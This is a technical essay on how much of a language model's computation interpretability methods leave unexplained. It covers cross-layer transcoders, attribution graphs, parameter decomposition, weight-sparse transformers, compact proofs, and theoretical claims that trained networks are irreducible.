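Sometimes there are so many error nodes that circuit tracing cannot find what caused an answer. Ameisen's team asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for password-stealing software in a prompt with scrambled capitalization, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error nodes, so the team could not trace what had triggered the latents associated with refusal. The CLT had probably seen little such text in training.

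Missing latents also make it hard to interpret a failure to find a mechanism. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote rhyming couplets, Lindsey and colleagues found latents for a planned rhyme, active before the line began, in about half of the poems they studied. In the other half, the model may not have planned ahead, or the CLT may have lacked latents for the planned words.

### Scores from 2026

Researchers outside Anthropic can now build these graphs too. A public library, which Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) introduced, works with openly available models, and other teams have since trained their own CLTs:

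| Study | Model | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge* | GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B | about 0.8 | about 0.95 |
| Zhuo and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.617 | 0.902 |

These figures don't show that the CLTs of Draye and colleagues are better, because the models differ and the prompts may too. Llama-3.2-1B has 16 layers and Qwen3-8B has 36, so influence in the larger model can pass through more steps, each with its own error. Zhuo's team averaged over 100 prompts and excluded easy ones, keeping only those where the model predicted the next token correctly with a probability below about 82%, and where that token was rare in ordinary text and had not appeared earlier in the prompt. The main text of *CLT-Forge* does not describe the prompts behind its averages. Its one example, 'The opposite of "large" is', is much more predictable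 and has a replacement score of 0.77.

The number of active latents matters as well. Zhuo and colleagues trained one CLT with JumpReLU and another with TopK, which allowed the same number of active latents at every layer. The JumpReLU version left more of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained (32.2% compared with 27.6%), but its replacement score was slightly higher (0.589 compared with 0.577). It had 452 active latents per token, compared with 360 for the TopK version, and Zhuo and colleagues attribute its higher score to the extra paths through latents. So a high replacement score may partly reflect an explanation that uses more latents.

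### Error nodes in circuits for a whole task

In earlier research on sparse feature circuits, Marks and colleagues treated SAE errors as nodes that a circuit could include. These circuits also consist of latents, but each covers a task, such as making a verb agree with its subject, instead of a single prompt.

The circuits that people read in this research had a faithfulness of 0.21, meaning that on their own they recovered about a fifth of the performance difference between an ablated model and the full one. Larger circuits can do better, but they are harder to read. Including error nodes also improves performance, but it doesn't explain anything.

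Performance collapsed when Marks's team removed the residual stream's error nodes, probably in part because an SAE in the residual stream must preserve all the information that later layers need. A transcoder's task is easier because it replaces only what one MLP adds. Because the two methods' error nodes represent different things, we can't use this result to estimate how much performance would drop if a transcoder's error nodes were removed.

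### Why did the model look there?

Attribution graphs also leave out why attention heads attend where they do, because the researchers freeze the attention patterns. The graphs do include the information that attention moves between tokens.

Ameisen's team illustrates the problem with a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph links the earlier "Sally" to the prediction, but it does not show that the model attended to "Sally" because it followed another "Aunt". That is how an induction head works, and it is the most interesting part of the computation. Researchers could already explain this behavior in tiny transformers in 2021, so the team acknowledges that its method might be a step backward here.

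When asked a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended, the model correctly answered "B", for 1945. The graph traced this answer to a latent that fires on tokens after "(b)", but not to anything that explains how the model knew that 1945 was right. Investigating further by hand, the team found three latents that seem to mark correct answers, and experiments confirmed that these latents play an important role. The team could only guess at the remaining steps.

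Neither score reflects these omissions. A graph without error nodes would score 1 on both, even if the crucial step were a head's choice of where to attend. The selection of prompts can also hide the problem. Zhuo's team excluded prompts whose next token had already appeared, which removed cases like "Sally", where the model repeats a word.

Explaining attention is harder because it depends on two places at once, the query at the current token and the key at an earlier one. If we write both residual streams as sums of latents, with strengths $a_i$ and $b_j$ and directions $d_i$ and $d_j$, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

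$$\sum_i \sum_j a_i\, b_j\; d_i^{\top} M d_j$$

where $M$ is a matrix specific to that head. A hundred latents at each position give 10,000 pairs, for one head and one pair of tokens. Errors multiply as well. If latents accounted for 80% of the query and 80% of the key, pairs of latents would account for only about 64% of the total. Ameisen and colleagues proposed this kind of breakdown but warned that the relevant behavior may be spread over several heads, so that looking at one at a time could mislead.

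Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) presented a method that explains attention patterns through interactions between features and adds this information to attribution graphs. In 2026, the research tool *CLT-Forge* still froze attention, and Draye's team lists tracing it as an important next step.

Graphs also show only active latents, although inactive ones can matter. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, "can't answer" latents are active by default, and latents for familiar people suppress them. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, researchers need to know what kept the "can't answer" latents off, but these latents don't appear in the graph. Ameisen's team found them by comparing prompts about known and unknown people, but has no general way to find the important inactive latents among tens of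 millions.

### Does the model work the way the graph shows?

Researchers check a graph by changing latents in the original model. In the Dallas example, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas latents and activated California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the Texas step is real, though it doesn't show that the rest of the graph is right.

In a broader test on 20 prompts, Ameisen's team switched off each latent and measured how much later latents changed. The graph's estimates of influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Part of this agreement comes from the experiment's design. The researchers held the MLP outputs of a few layers at precomputed values and kept attention frozen, which nearly guaranteed that the test would confirm the direct links. Only effects that pass through an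 intermediate latent really test the graph.

The team also made the same changes to the original model and to the version with a CLT and error nodes, then compared the responses. One layer later, the responses pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the normalized squared error was about 0.4. The gap between them grew considerably over the following layers. Larger dictionaries, which had better scores, showed signs of being slightly less faithful by this measure.

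The researchers often had to set latents to a negative multiple of their normal value to change the model's prediction noticeably, because setting them to zero was not enough. They suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism, even when the latents play the expected role.

The short paths that give CLTs better scores may be partly an artifact. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a path of seven Copenhagen latents. The CLT replaced them with latents in the first layer that write directly to later layers. The CLT's graph is easier to read, but it omits the way latents for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthen each other along the way in the per-layer graph. If the original model also works like that, the CLT's graph is the less accurate account of how the model reaches "Denmark", despite its higher replacement score.

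## Do better methods shrink the remainder?

Researchers have trained many SAEs on language models only since 2023, so the errors may arise because the method is new. If so, newer methods should leave less unexplained. But a longer explanation can nearly always cover more, so a fair test compares methods at the same length.

Suppose an older method explains 70% of a network's activity with 50 active latents per token, and a newer one explains 80% with 200. The newer method isn't necessarily better, because the older one might reach 85% if it also used 200 latents. To compare them, researchers need to plot the share explained against the length of the explanation for both. A long enough explanation can always reduce the remainder to zero, because it can be a full copy of the network's weights, so the better method is the one that explains more at lengths people can still read.

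### Newer designs for sparse dictionaries

Researchers have improved SAEs mostly by changing how they choose the active latents. Besides the ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK rules, there are Gated SAEs, which select the active latents and compute their strengths in separate steps to avoid the shrinkage of ReLU SAEs. BatchTopK, a variant of TopK, fixes the total number of active latents for a batch of tokens, so difficult tokens can use more latents than easy ones.

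Zhuo and colleagues compared four such designs for cross-layer transcoders on one model, Qwen3-8B-Base. Each transcoder had 32,768 latents in each of the model's 36 layers. Per-layer TopK activates ten latents in every layer. Their own design, Cross-Layer TopK, activates the 360 strongest latents regardless of layer.

| Design | Active latents per token | Variance unexplained | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|
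| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 41.2% |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 289 | 29.0% | not given |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.6% | 3.0% |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.1% | 3.2% |

Only the two TopK designs in the last rows have equally long explanations, and the newer one's error is just 2% lower than the older one's. Cross-Layer TopK moves latents from the last layers to the middle ones, where Per-Layer TopK left more than 40% of the variance unexplained. The error fell by 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points in the five hardest layers but rose by up to 2.2 points in the last nine.

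JumpReLU did worst despite using the most latents, but this is weak evidence against it because better tuning might improve its result. Zhuo's team found it sensitive to the weight of its penalty, and 41% of its latents had died. BatchTopK left 27.0% unexplained during training, when it could compare latents across a whole batch. In normal use it relies on thresholds estimated in advance, which were too high, so fewer latents fired and the error rose to 29.0%.

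To judge whether such gains are large, we can compare them with the gains from a bigger dictionary. Zhuo's team varied the number of latents per layer, $m$, and the average number active per layer, $k$, one at a time, and found

$$\text{FVU} \propto m^{-0.16} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{FVU} \propto k^{-0.13}$$

By the first formula, switching from Per-Layer to Cross-Layer TopK lowers the error as much as making the dictionary 14% larger, and switching from JumpReLU to Per-Layer TopK lowers it as much as making the dictionary 2.6 times as large. Halving the error would take about 76 times as many latents in the dictionary, or about 200 times as many active latents, some 74,000 per token, which is too many for anyone to read. These figures are extrapolated from a fourfold range of dictionary sizes, which is too narrow to show whether the error would level off above zero, as it seemed to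 in the SAEs for GPT-4.

The dictionary is already very long. A CLT latent needs 4,096 numbers for every layer it writes to, so the output directions of one of these CLTs contain about 89 billion numbers, roughly eleven times the number of weights in Qwen3-8B. The list of latents active on one token is short, but interpreting it requires this dictionary.

Other improvements have been modest or limited to certain models. A better encoder cut the error of existing SAEs by 3% to 5%. Removing massive activations before training helped greatly on Qwen-2.5-7B but little on most other models, and ReSAE's better predictions came with longer explanations. Dictionary designs are still improving, but recent gains at a fixed explanation length are small compared with the roughly one quarter of the variance that remains unexplained.

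### Splitting up the weights

Some researchers think the activation dictionary is itself the problem. A transcoder imitates an MLP with a much wider network, which may not compute its outputs the way the MLP does. Parameter decomposition instead splits the original network's weights into simple parts, only a few of which should matter on any one token.

An early version of this method needed a great deal of memory because each part was as large as the whole network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduced a cheaper version. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, developed it further and applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Their method, VPD, writes each weight matrix $W$ as

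$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top} + \Delta$$

Each part $u_c v_c^{\top}$ reads one direction, $v_c$, from the incoming activation and writes one direction, $u_c$. The matrix $\Delta$ holds whatever the parts do not add up to. Training then works as follows:

1. A second network estimates how important each part is on each token, from 0 to 1.
2. The method weakens the unimportant parts by varying amounts. It can scale a part with importance 0 by any factor from 0 to 1, but it leaves a part with importance 1 alone.
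3. The model runs with the altered weights, and training penalizes any change in its predictions.
4. Training also penalizes importance, so that few parts count as important on each token.

The method chooses some of the scaling factors at random and searches for others that do as much damage as possible. Without this step, it could create a separate part for every training text, mark only that part as important, and reproduce the model's output perfectly with a giant lookup table. Such a table gives the wrong output when unimportant parts are partly switched on in arbitrary combinations.

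The finished decomposition had about 10,000 working parts, of which an average of 205 were important on a token. Bushnaq's team measured the loss with different parts in use, always leaving out $\Delta$. They also noted how far through its own training the original model had been when it reached the same loss:

| Parts in use | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
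| All parts on every token | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant parts scaled at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The parts add up to almost the whole model, but an explanation that uses all of them on every token is long. With only the 205 or so important parts, the loss rises by 0.23, so the model typically gives the correct token about a fifth less probability. The 26.9% is a poor measure of how much a short explanation covers, because random scaling leaves unimportant parts at about half strength on average.

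Bushnaq and colleagues compare these figures with the 10% that OpenAI's team reported for its largest GPT-4 SAE. VPD replaced the attention and MLP weights in every layer, while the SAE replaced the activations at one layer, so by this measure VPD did well. But the models the two methods were applied to differ enormously in size, and Bushnaq's team warns that the comparison assumes both models used their training compute about equally well.

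In a harsher test, Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the scaling factors that changed the model's predictions the most, scaling only parts that VPD had marked as safe to weaken. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.8 after 80, and 40 after 320, when the predictions no longer had anything to do with the original ones. Perfect robustness may be too much to expect, because a search can combine tiny interference from many unused parts into a large effect that would never occur in practice. The researchers say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough.

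They also compared VPD with transcoders by replacing all four MLPs at once and plotting the rise in loss against the length of the explanation. Length is hard to define because a CLT latent writes to several layers, while VPD splits each MLP into two matrices. They therefore measured it in three ways: active parts per weight matrix or latents per layer, active parts or latents needed to rebuild one MLP, and the total number of weights they contain. On all three measures, VPD raised the loss less than transcoders did at the same length.

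But the test favored VPD, which trains on the model's final predictions, while a transcoder normally trains to copy each layer's output. When the researchers trained and tested all the methods on a range of matching objectives, VPD's lead disappeared, though the transcoders tended to overfit to whichever objective they had trained on. Ordinary transcoders had latents about as coherent as VPD's parts, but transcoders trained end to end, meaning on the final predictions, had less coherent ones. End-to-end training may therefore make transcoders more accurate but harder to interpret.

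VPD's clearest advantage is in the total length of its explanation. As the number of available parts rose eightfold, the number VPD used stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. (This count and the earlier 10,000 use different definitions of a working part.) Transcoders used nearly all the extra latents they were given, often by splitting one latent into several narrower ones. So VPD seems to find a list of parts with a natural length, at least in this model. The loss did not improve with the extra parts, so they did not shrink the remainder.

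Parameter decomposition also applies to attention, which attribution graphs built from transcoders usually hold fixed. In the small model's second layer, one part of the query matrix and one part of the key matrix together make several heads attend to recent tokens. Removing this pair's contribution eliminated this attention to recent tokens in every head that had shown it strongly or moderately. Analyzing each head separately would have missed this shared mechanism.

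VPD is difficult to scale up. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, ran it on one weight matrix from each of three larger models. They evaluated the resulting parts with an intruder test, in which a language model sees four texts that activate a part and one that does not, and has to pick the odd one out. On Gemma-2-2B, VPD's parts scored 0.20, the same as guessing, while parts from their own method scored 0.62.

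That method ties each part of a weight matrix to one latent of an activation dictionary, so it still needs the dictionary that parameter decomposition was supposed to replace. It also omits VPD's ablation tests, which gave mixed or negative results when Cao and colleagues added them. They ran VPD themselves, on single matrices instead of whole models. Their result therefore does not show that VPD cannot work at this scale, though nobody has yet shown that it does.

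### Training networks to have small circuits

Another approach is to change the network. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained transformers on Python code, setting all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero after each training step. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron was connected to only a few others.

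They then tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two completions, such as whether to end a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a target loss with everything outside it frozen at its average value. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same pretraining loss. The team could make its circuits as accurate as it liked by including more connections.

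The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which determines the closing mark. The researchers' explanation covers the whole circuit, including what each connection does.

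Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with only one bracket. This happened in the full model, not only in the circuit, and in similarly capable dense models.

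These accounts are nearly complete for their tasks but not for the network. The core of the bracket circuit uses only four connections, but its six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and components left out of the simplified account have another 1,217. Explaining everything these components do on other text would require understanding the other connections too.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested how far one can get by examining single weights. They deleted one weight, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a rule for when the weight matters, such as "the previous token is a quotation mark". They then restored the weight only where the rule applied, and afterwards only where it did not. The rule's score is

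$$\min(\text{recovery},\ 1 - \text{inverse})$$

where "recovery" is the share of the lost performance that returns in the first case and "inverse" the share that returns in the second. If a weight's deletion raises the loss by 0.0010, and restoring it where the rule applies removes 0.0008 of this while restoring it elsewhere removes 0.0002, the score is 0.8. A rule passed if it scored at least 0.75 and applied to no more than half of all tokens.

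On text that the language model had not seen, 15% of the nonzero weights in the OpenAI model reliably passed the test. In a second sparse model, trained on simple stories, 9.6% did, compared with 1.5% in a dense model with the same architecture as the story model and 0.4% in Pythia-70M. Sparse training therefore made single weights far easier to explain, but at least 85% of the nonzero ones still had no reliable short rule. Many of those have almost no effect on the loss, yet even among the weights with large effects, only about a quarter passed. The test also covers only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

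Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both for training and in use. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues added weights while keeping the number of nonzero ones fixed, which made their models more capable without making the circuits larger. But they had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

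They therefore also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with bridges, small maps that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write a single quote. A similar edit on another task had a weaker effect. The team calls this work preliminary. If it succeeds, the remainder for the dense model would include both what people fail to understand in the sparse model and whatever the two models compute differently.

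### Networks explained almost completely

Researchers have come closest to removing the remainder in tiny networks trained on a single mathematical task. In 2023, Neel Nanda and several colleagues worked out how a one-layer transformer adds two numbers modulo 113, meaning that it gives the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. The network treats each number as an angle and gives each candidate answer $c$ a score close to

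$$\sum_k \alpha_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the inputs, $k$ runs over a few whole numbers and $\alpha_k$ are weights. Every cosine equals 1 when $c$ is correct. With $k = 1$ alone, an answer that is off by one would score 0.998, almost as much as the right one. With $k = 40$ it would score −0.61, so the sum of several cosines separates the answers clearly. There are only 12,769 possible questions, so anyone can check the account on all of them.

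In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned an explanation into a mathematical guarantee on a similarly small task. They trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with a single attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks got 99.92% of the possible inputs right.

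The attention a number receives hardly depends on its position, but grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number increases by 1. If the two largest numbers are 50 and 51, the network gives 51 about 77% of its attention. It then copies whatever it attends to into its output.

To prove that a network is accurate, one can run it on all 16.8 million possible inputs. This gives the exact accuracy but takes a lot of computation and no understanding. The explanation makes shorter proofs possible because it shows which inputs can be treated together. Whatever it does not account for, the proof must assume to be as harmful as possible. Gross and colleagues tried 102 kinds of proof, including these:

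| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group together all sufficiently small numbers | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding two components | about 2 million | 34.9% |

The networks are equally accurate in every row, and only the length of the proof and how it uses the explanation change. Further simplifications, which would save more computation in larger networks, gave bounds between 28% and 68%, and some crude ways of bounding the errors gave practically zero. The proofs also show how faithful the explanation is. One group of proofs treats the attention scores as depending only on the size of the attended number. In networks where this was closer to true, the proven accuracy was higher, though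 the proofs were equally long.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) discusses compact proofs as a way to assess an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together. A plot of the share of behavior explained against the explanation's length makes the same comparison, but a proof gives a guarantee instead of an average over test inputs. Proofs are also stricter than causal scrubbing or ablation, because errors that happen to cancel cannot improve a proof's score.

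Because the proofs are strict, even a small unexplained remainder can greatly weaken what they guarantee. The matrix that determines the attention scores has one dominant component, about 620 times as large as the next, and its unexplained remainder is tiny. But this matrix is the product of several others, and the shortest proofs avoid multiplying them out. They approximate each factor separately and assume that the leftover errors combine in the worst possible way. The estimated total error is then orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof guarantees almost nothing.

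If 100 unrelated errors each add or subtract 1, their sum is typically about 10, but a proof that uses no information about their signs must allow for 100. In a network with more layers, the gap between typical and worst-case errors can keep growing. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors don't build up in real networks. They suggest that future work might replace the worst case with an estimate of the typical one, which would shorten the argument but mean it was no longer a proof.

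## Does the remainder show that networks are irreducible?

Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why the small errors in a network don't build up. If so, part of the remainder has no explanation to find. Other writers make the stronger claim that trained networks as a whole resist explanation, and some offer proofs. Whether the measured remainder supports that claim depends on what "irreducible" means.

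### Three ways to resist explanation

One method can fail to explain a network that another method explains well. For example, in the toy network that stores only the difference between two rare features, the best linear formula leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained, while a simple nonlinear rule leaves very little.

A network can also be incompressible, which means that no description much shorter than the network reproduces what it does. Suppose a network has memorized a random output, 0 or 1, for each of a million inputs. A complete description of its behavior then needs about a million bits, because there are too few shorter descriptions to give each possible set of outputs its own. But we can still predict any one output easily by looking it up.

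Finally, a process can be computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can predict its result faster than by running it. The term comes from the physicist Stephen Wolfram. One of his favorite examples, rule 30, starts with a row of black and white cells and computes each new row from the one before. A cell turns black if its left neighbor was black and both the cell and its right neighbor were white, or if its left neighbor was white and at least one of the other two was black. Although the rule is simple, there is no known shortcut for finding the color of the middle cell after a million steps.

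Evidence that a network is incompressible is not evidence that it is computationally irreducible, or the reverse. Rule 30 has a short description but no known shortcut, while any entry in the coin-flip table can be looked up directly even though the table has no short description. Computational irreducibility doesn't create a remainder by itself, since the one-sentence rule reproduces every cell of rule 30 exactly.

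A transformer predicts each token with a fixed amount of arithmetic, so anyone who has the weights can easily predict its output by running it. A lack of shortcuts would matter more for questions about huge numbers of inputs, such as whether a model would ever give a certain kind of answer. A shortcut does exist for at least one kind of tiny network. Gross and colleagues' proofs guarantee high accuracy and take far less computation than running every input.

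### Computations that happen to work

In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), Wolfram argued that training finds computations that have no explanation that people could understand. He based this view on a system simple enough to inspect directly, a grid of black and white cells in which each position applies one of two fixed rules to the cells above it. The choice of rule at each position plays the role of a weight. To train the grid, Wolfram repeatedly switched the rule at a random position and kept the change unless the result got worse.

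One task was to make the pattern that grows from a single black cell die out after exactly 50 steps. Another was to compute a simple function whose input was the position of a black cell in the top row and whose output was the position of a black cell in the bottom row. Training succeeded on both, and the function took 50,000 random changes. Different runs gave different grids, and most looked complicated, with no mechanism that Wolfram could identify. The first task does have a simple solution, which needs the second rule at only one well-chosen position, but random changes normally miss it.

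Wolfram concludes that training picks out a computation that "just happens to achieve the right results". He compares a trained network to a wall built from whatever stones were lying around. The only explanation for the wall's pattern is that those stones were available. He therefore expects no general explanation of how such systems work, and thinks that forcing them to be understandable would take away much of their power.

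None of this has been proved for neural networks. Wolfram inferred irreducibility largely from how complicated the grids looked, which is a poor guide. In some of his grids, the two rules are And, which makes a cell black if both cells above it are black, and Xor, which makes it black if exactly one of them is. If every position uses Xor, a random top row produces random-looking rows all the way down, but each cell can be computed without running every step. After 64 steps, for example, each cell depends on only two cells of the top row.

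The messiness also depended on how Wolfram trained the grids. For a similar survival task, he started from a uniform grid, made the single best change at each step, and reached what he calls a very mechanical solution. The same procedure got stuck when the task was to compute the function. Developers train real networks with gradients rather than random changes, and some of the results are orderly. The transformer that learned to add modulo 113 ended up with a sum of a few cosines, although Wolfram expects training to find irreducible processes even for very simple problems. The arithmetic mechanism that Nikankin and colleagues studied is closer to the irregular collection of parts Wolfram describes, but people can interpret most of those parts.

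Wolfram holds that every computationally irreducible system contains pockets of reducibility, where simple laws apply, as the gas laws do to a mass of colliding molecules. This makes his view hard to test, because he can count every mechanism that researchers explain as a pocket and every failure as irreducibility. His view doesn't predict how large the remainder should be or whether it should shrink as dictionaries grow, but it does predict that understandable networks will be less capable. OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers partly fit this prediction, since they need far more computation than dense models of similar ability. However, the extra computation needed for understandable circuits may fall.

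Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that a general science of neural networks is possible. They think the obstacle is complexity, not opacity, because researchers can record every weight, activation and gradient. As evidence that a theory is emerging, they cite simplified networks that mathematicians can solve exactly, simple laws for quantities such as a model's performance, and similar behavior across different systems.

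The two sides disagree less than they seem to about the remainder. Simon and colleagues want a theory of coarse averages and say they do not want one that covers everything, since a map as detailed as the world would be as big as the world. Wolfram also expects regularities in averages, but doubts that they will reveal how a network processes information. Even an exact law for how the loss falls with training might not help explain why a model completed one sentence with "Austin".

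### What the complexity theorems prove

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, offers an actual proof, and one that covers every kind of explanation. It uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something. Rao treats the model $f$ and its explanation $g$ as two functions from inputs to outputs, and writes $K$ for their complexity. The complexity gap theorem is

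$$K(g) < K(f) - c \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; f(x) \neq g(x) \text{ for at least one input } x$$

where $c$ is a constant. The proof is short. If $g$ gave the same output as $f$ on every input, the two would be the same function, and the program for $g$ would also compute $f$. The shortest program for $f$ would then be no longer than the one for $g$, which contradicts the assumption.

The theorem guarantees only one wrong output. A model could correctly say whether any number is even, except for one 200-digit number that follows no pattern. Describing this model completely would take about 660 extra bits to record the exception. The explanation "it checks whether the number is even" leaves out those bits, so it is imperfect, as the theorem requires, but the average remainder would be practically zero. The theorem is therefore compatible with an explanation that recovers 99.99% of the loss, and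 it gives no reason to expect 65% or 90% instead.

Researchers also can't check how far the theorem limits a particular network, because no general procedure can compute Kolmogorov complexity. An 8-billion-weight model stored at 16 bits per weight has a complexity of at most about 128 billion bits, and the true figure could be much lower. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) observe that people understand the code that trains a network far better than the trained network. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system, learned Go by playing against itself, so the rules of the game, the training program and the starting value for its random numbers are in principle enough to regenerate all its weights. Together they are a tiny description of the network that leaves no remainder, but a person could learn almost nothing from them about why the network chose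 a move.

Short descriptions are not always understandable. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) proposes judging explanations by their length, but acknowledges that standard complexity measures assume unlimited computing capacity and so model people poorly.

The theorem also doesn't account for what the largest dictionaries leave out. The cross-layer transcoders that Zhuo and colleagues trained on Qwen3-8B have about eleven times as many parameters as the model, so they are not obviously simpler than it. The theorem doesn't rule out a perfect score for an explanation that long, so something else must cause the quarter of the variance that the transcoders leave unexplained.

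Rao also discusses how the length of explanations grows with the number of inputs. If a function changes at a limited rate, we can describe it by dividing the space of inputs into small boxes and recording one value for each. With ten intervals per input, two inputs need 100 boxes and ten inputs need 10 billion. Many functions have shorter explanations, though. "Return the first input" is a complete description however many inputs there are. It has no error, which contradicts Rao's claim that short explanations of every function that changes at a limited rate have a minimum error. More usefully for interpretability, Rao shows that explanations of a limited region of inputs can be much simpler than explanations of the whole function.

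Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove a different limit, which involves how well the model performs. Up to small terms, it is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{loss in bits}] + \text{length of explanation} \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,C(Y \mid X)\,]$$

Here $X$ is an input, $Y$ is an output drawn from the model's environment, and $C(Y \mid X)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $Y$ when given $X$. The loss covers the whole output, not one token. The explanation must be completely faithful, meaning that a program can use it to compute the model's probabilities to any desired precision.

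This holds because the explanation can be used to compress text. Someone with a completely faithful explanation can calculate the probability the model gives to every possible output, and then encode the true output $Y$ in about as many bits as the model's loss on it. The explanation and the encoded output together make up a program that prints $Y$, so they can't be shorter than the shortest such program. If the environment is complicated and the loss is small, the explanation has to be long.

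Suzuki and Wang conclude that when a model performs well in a complex environment, no explanation of it can be both interpretable and completely faithful. They advise researchers to give up complete faithfulness and explain only the parts of a model's behavior that matter for its use.

The inequality is much weaker than this conclusion suggests, at least for text. A program can always contain the output and print it, so $C(Y \mid X)$ is never much larger than the output itself. A 500-word answer has about 3,000 characters, or 24,000 bits in a plain text file, so for a chatbot that gives such answers, the inequality can't require an explanation longer than about one page. For an image of a million pixels, the limit could be as high as 24 million bits, or about a thousand pages. Treating thousands of questions as a single input would also raise the limit, but the losses on those questions add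 up too, and for an imperfect model they eventually satisfy the inequality without any explanation.

Both theorems concern perfect explanations, which no one expects to find for a large model. Neither gives a minimum for the share of variance or loss that an explanation of a given length must leave unexplained.

Other results concern how much computation it takes to find an explanation. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) studies questions such as which pixels of an image, if held fixed, guarantee that a classifier keeps its answer whatever happens to the rest. A computer can quickly find a set from which no pixel can be dropped without losing the guarantee if the classifier is a decision tree, but the task is NP-hard for neural networks, so every known method takes an enormous amount of time in the worst cases. An image of only 30 pixels already has about a billion sets to consider.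 The paper also proves that the task becomes NP-hard for decision trees if the guarantee has to cover only realistic images and a neural network decides which images are realistic. A short explanation may still exist when finding it takes a great deal of computation, and the worst cases may not resemble the networks people train.

### Would a full explanation be an expert system?

The leading approach to AI in the 1980s was the expert system, a program that applied if-then rules based on interviews with specialists. Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, uses the failure of this approach in an argument by contradiction:

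1. Suppose that people could fully explain a large language model.
2. There would then be a set of human-readable rules that describes what the model does on every input.
3. Such a set of rules is equivalent to an expert system.
4. Forty years of experience show that expert systems are strictly weaker than language models.
5. The rules therefore can't cover everything the model does, which contradicts the assumption.

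Cheng concludes from this that the valuable abilities of a language model are exactly the ones that no readable rules can capture. Cheng considers this claim stronger than Rao's theorem, because Rao finds only a trade-off between explainability and capability.

The argument uses "expert system" in two senses. In the third step it means any set of readable rules, however long. In the fourth it means the systems that people built, which had only as many rules as specialists could put into words and programmers could type. The weakness of those systems does not show that a billion rules extracted from a network, instead of from interviews, would also be weak. The same reasoning would lead from the poor play of chess programs in 1960 to the false conclusion that no program can play well.

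Cheng anticipates this objection and replies that the obstacle is structural, not a matter of quantity. The example is a master butcher in the *Zhuangzi*, an ancient Chinese text. The best angle for his wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force and angle of the previous cut. Cheng argues that no list of discrete rules can capture the skill because everything depends continuously on everything else. Yet Cheng accepts in the same paper that a thick enough manual could in theory describe any phenomenon and is impossible only in practice, which is an argument about quantity.

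A system whose parts all depend continuously on one another can still be explained. Each planet's path depends on the positions of all the others, and a few equations describe how. A language model running on a computer is also already a list of discrete instructions applied to numbers with a limited number of digits. Wolfram found that his small networks still worked when he restricted their weights to a fixed set of discrete values. The instructions that run a language model are too numerous and obscure to count as an explanation, but they show that discrete rules can reproduce everything the model does.

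Cheng's conclusion also goes further than the argument supports, even if we accept every step. If no readable rules cover everything a model does, the rules miss some of its abilities, but not necessarily all the valuable ones.

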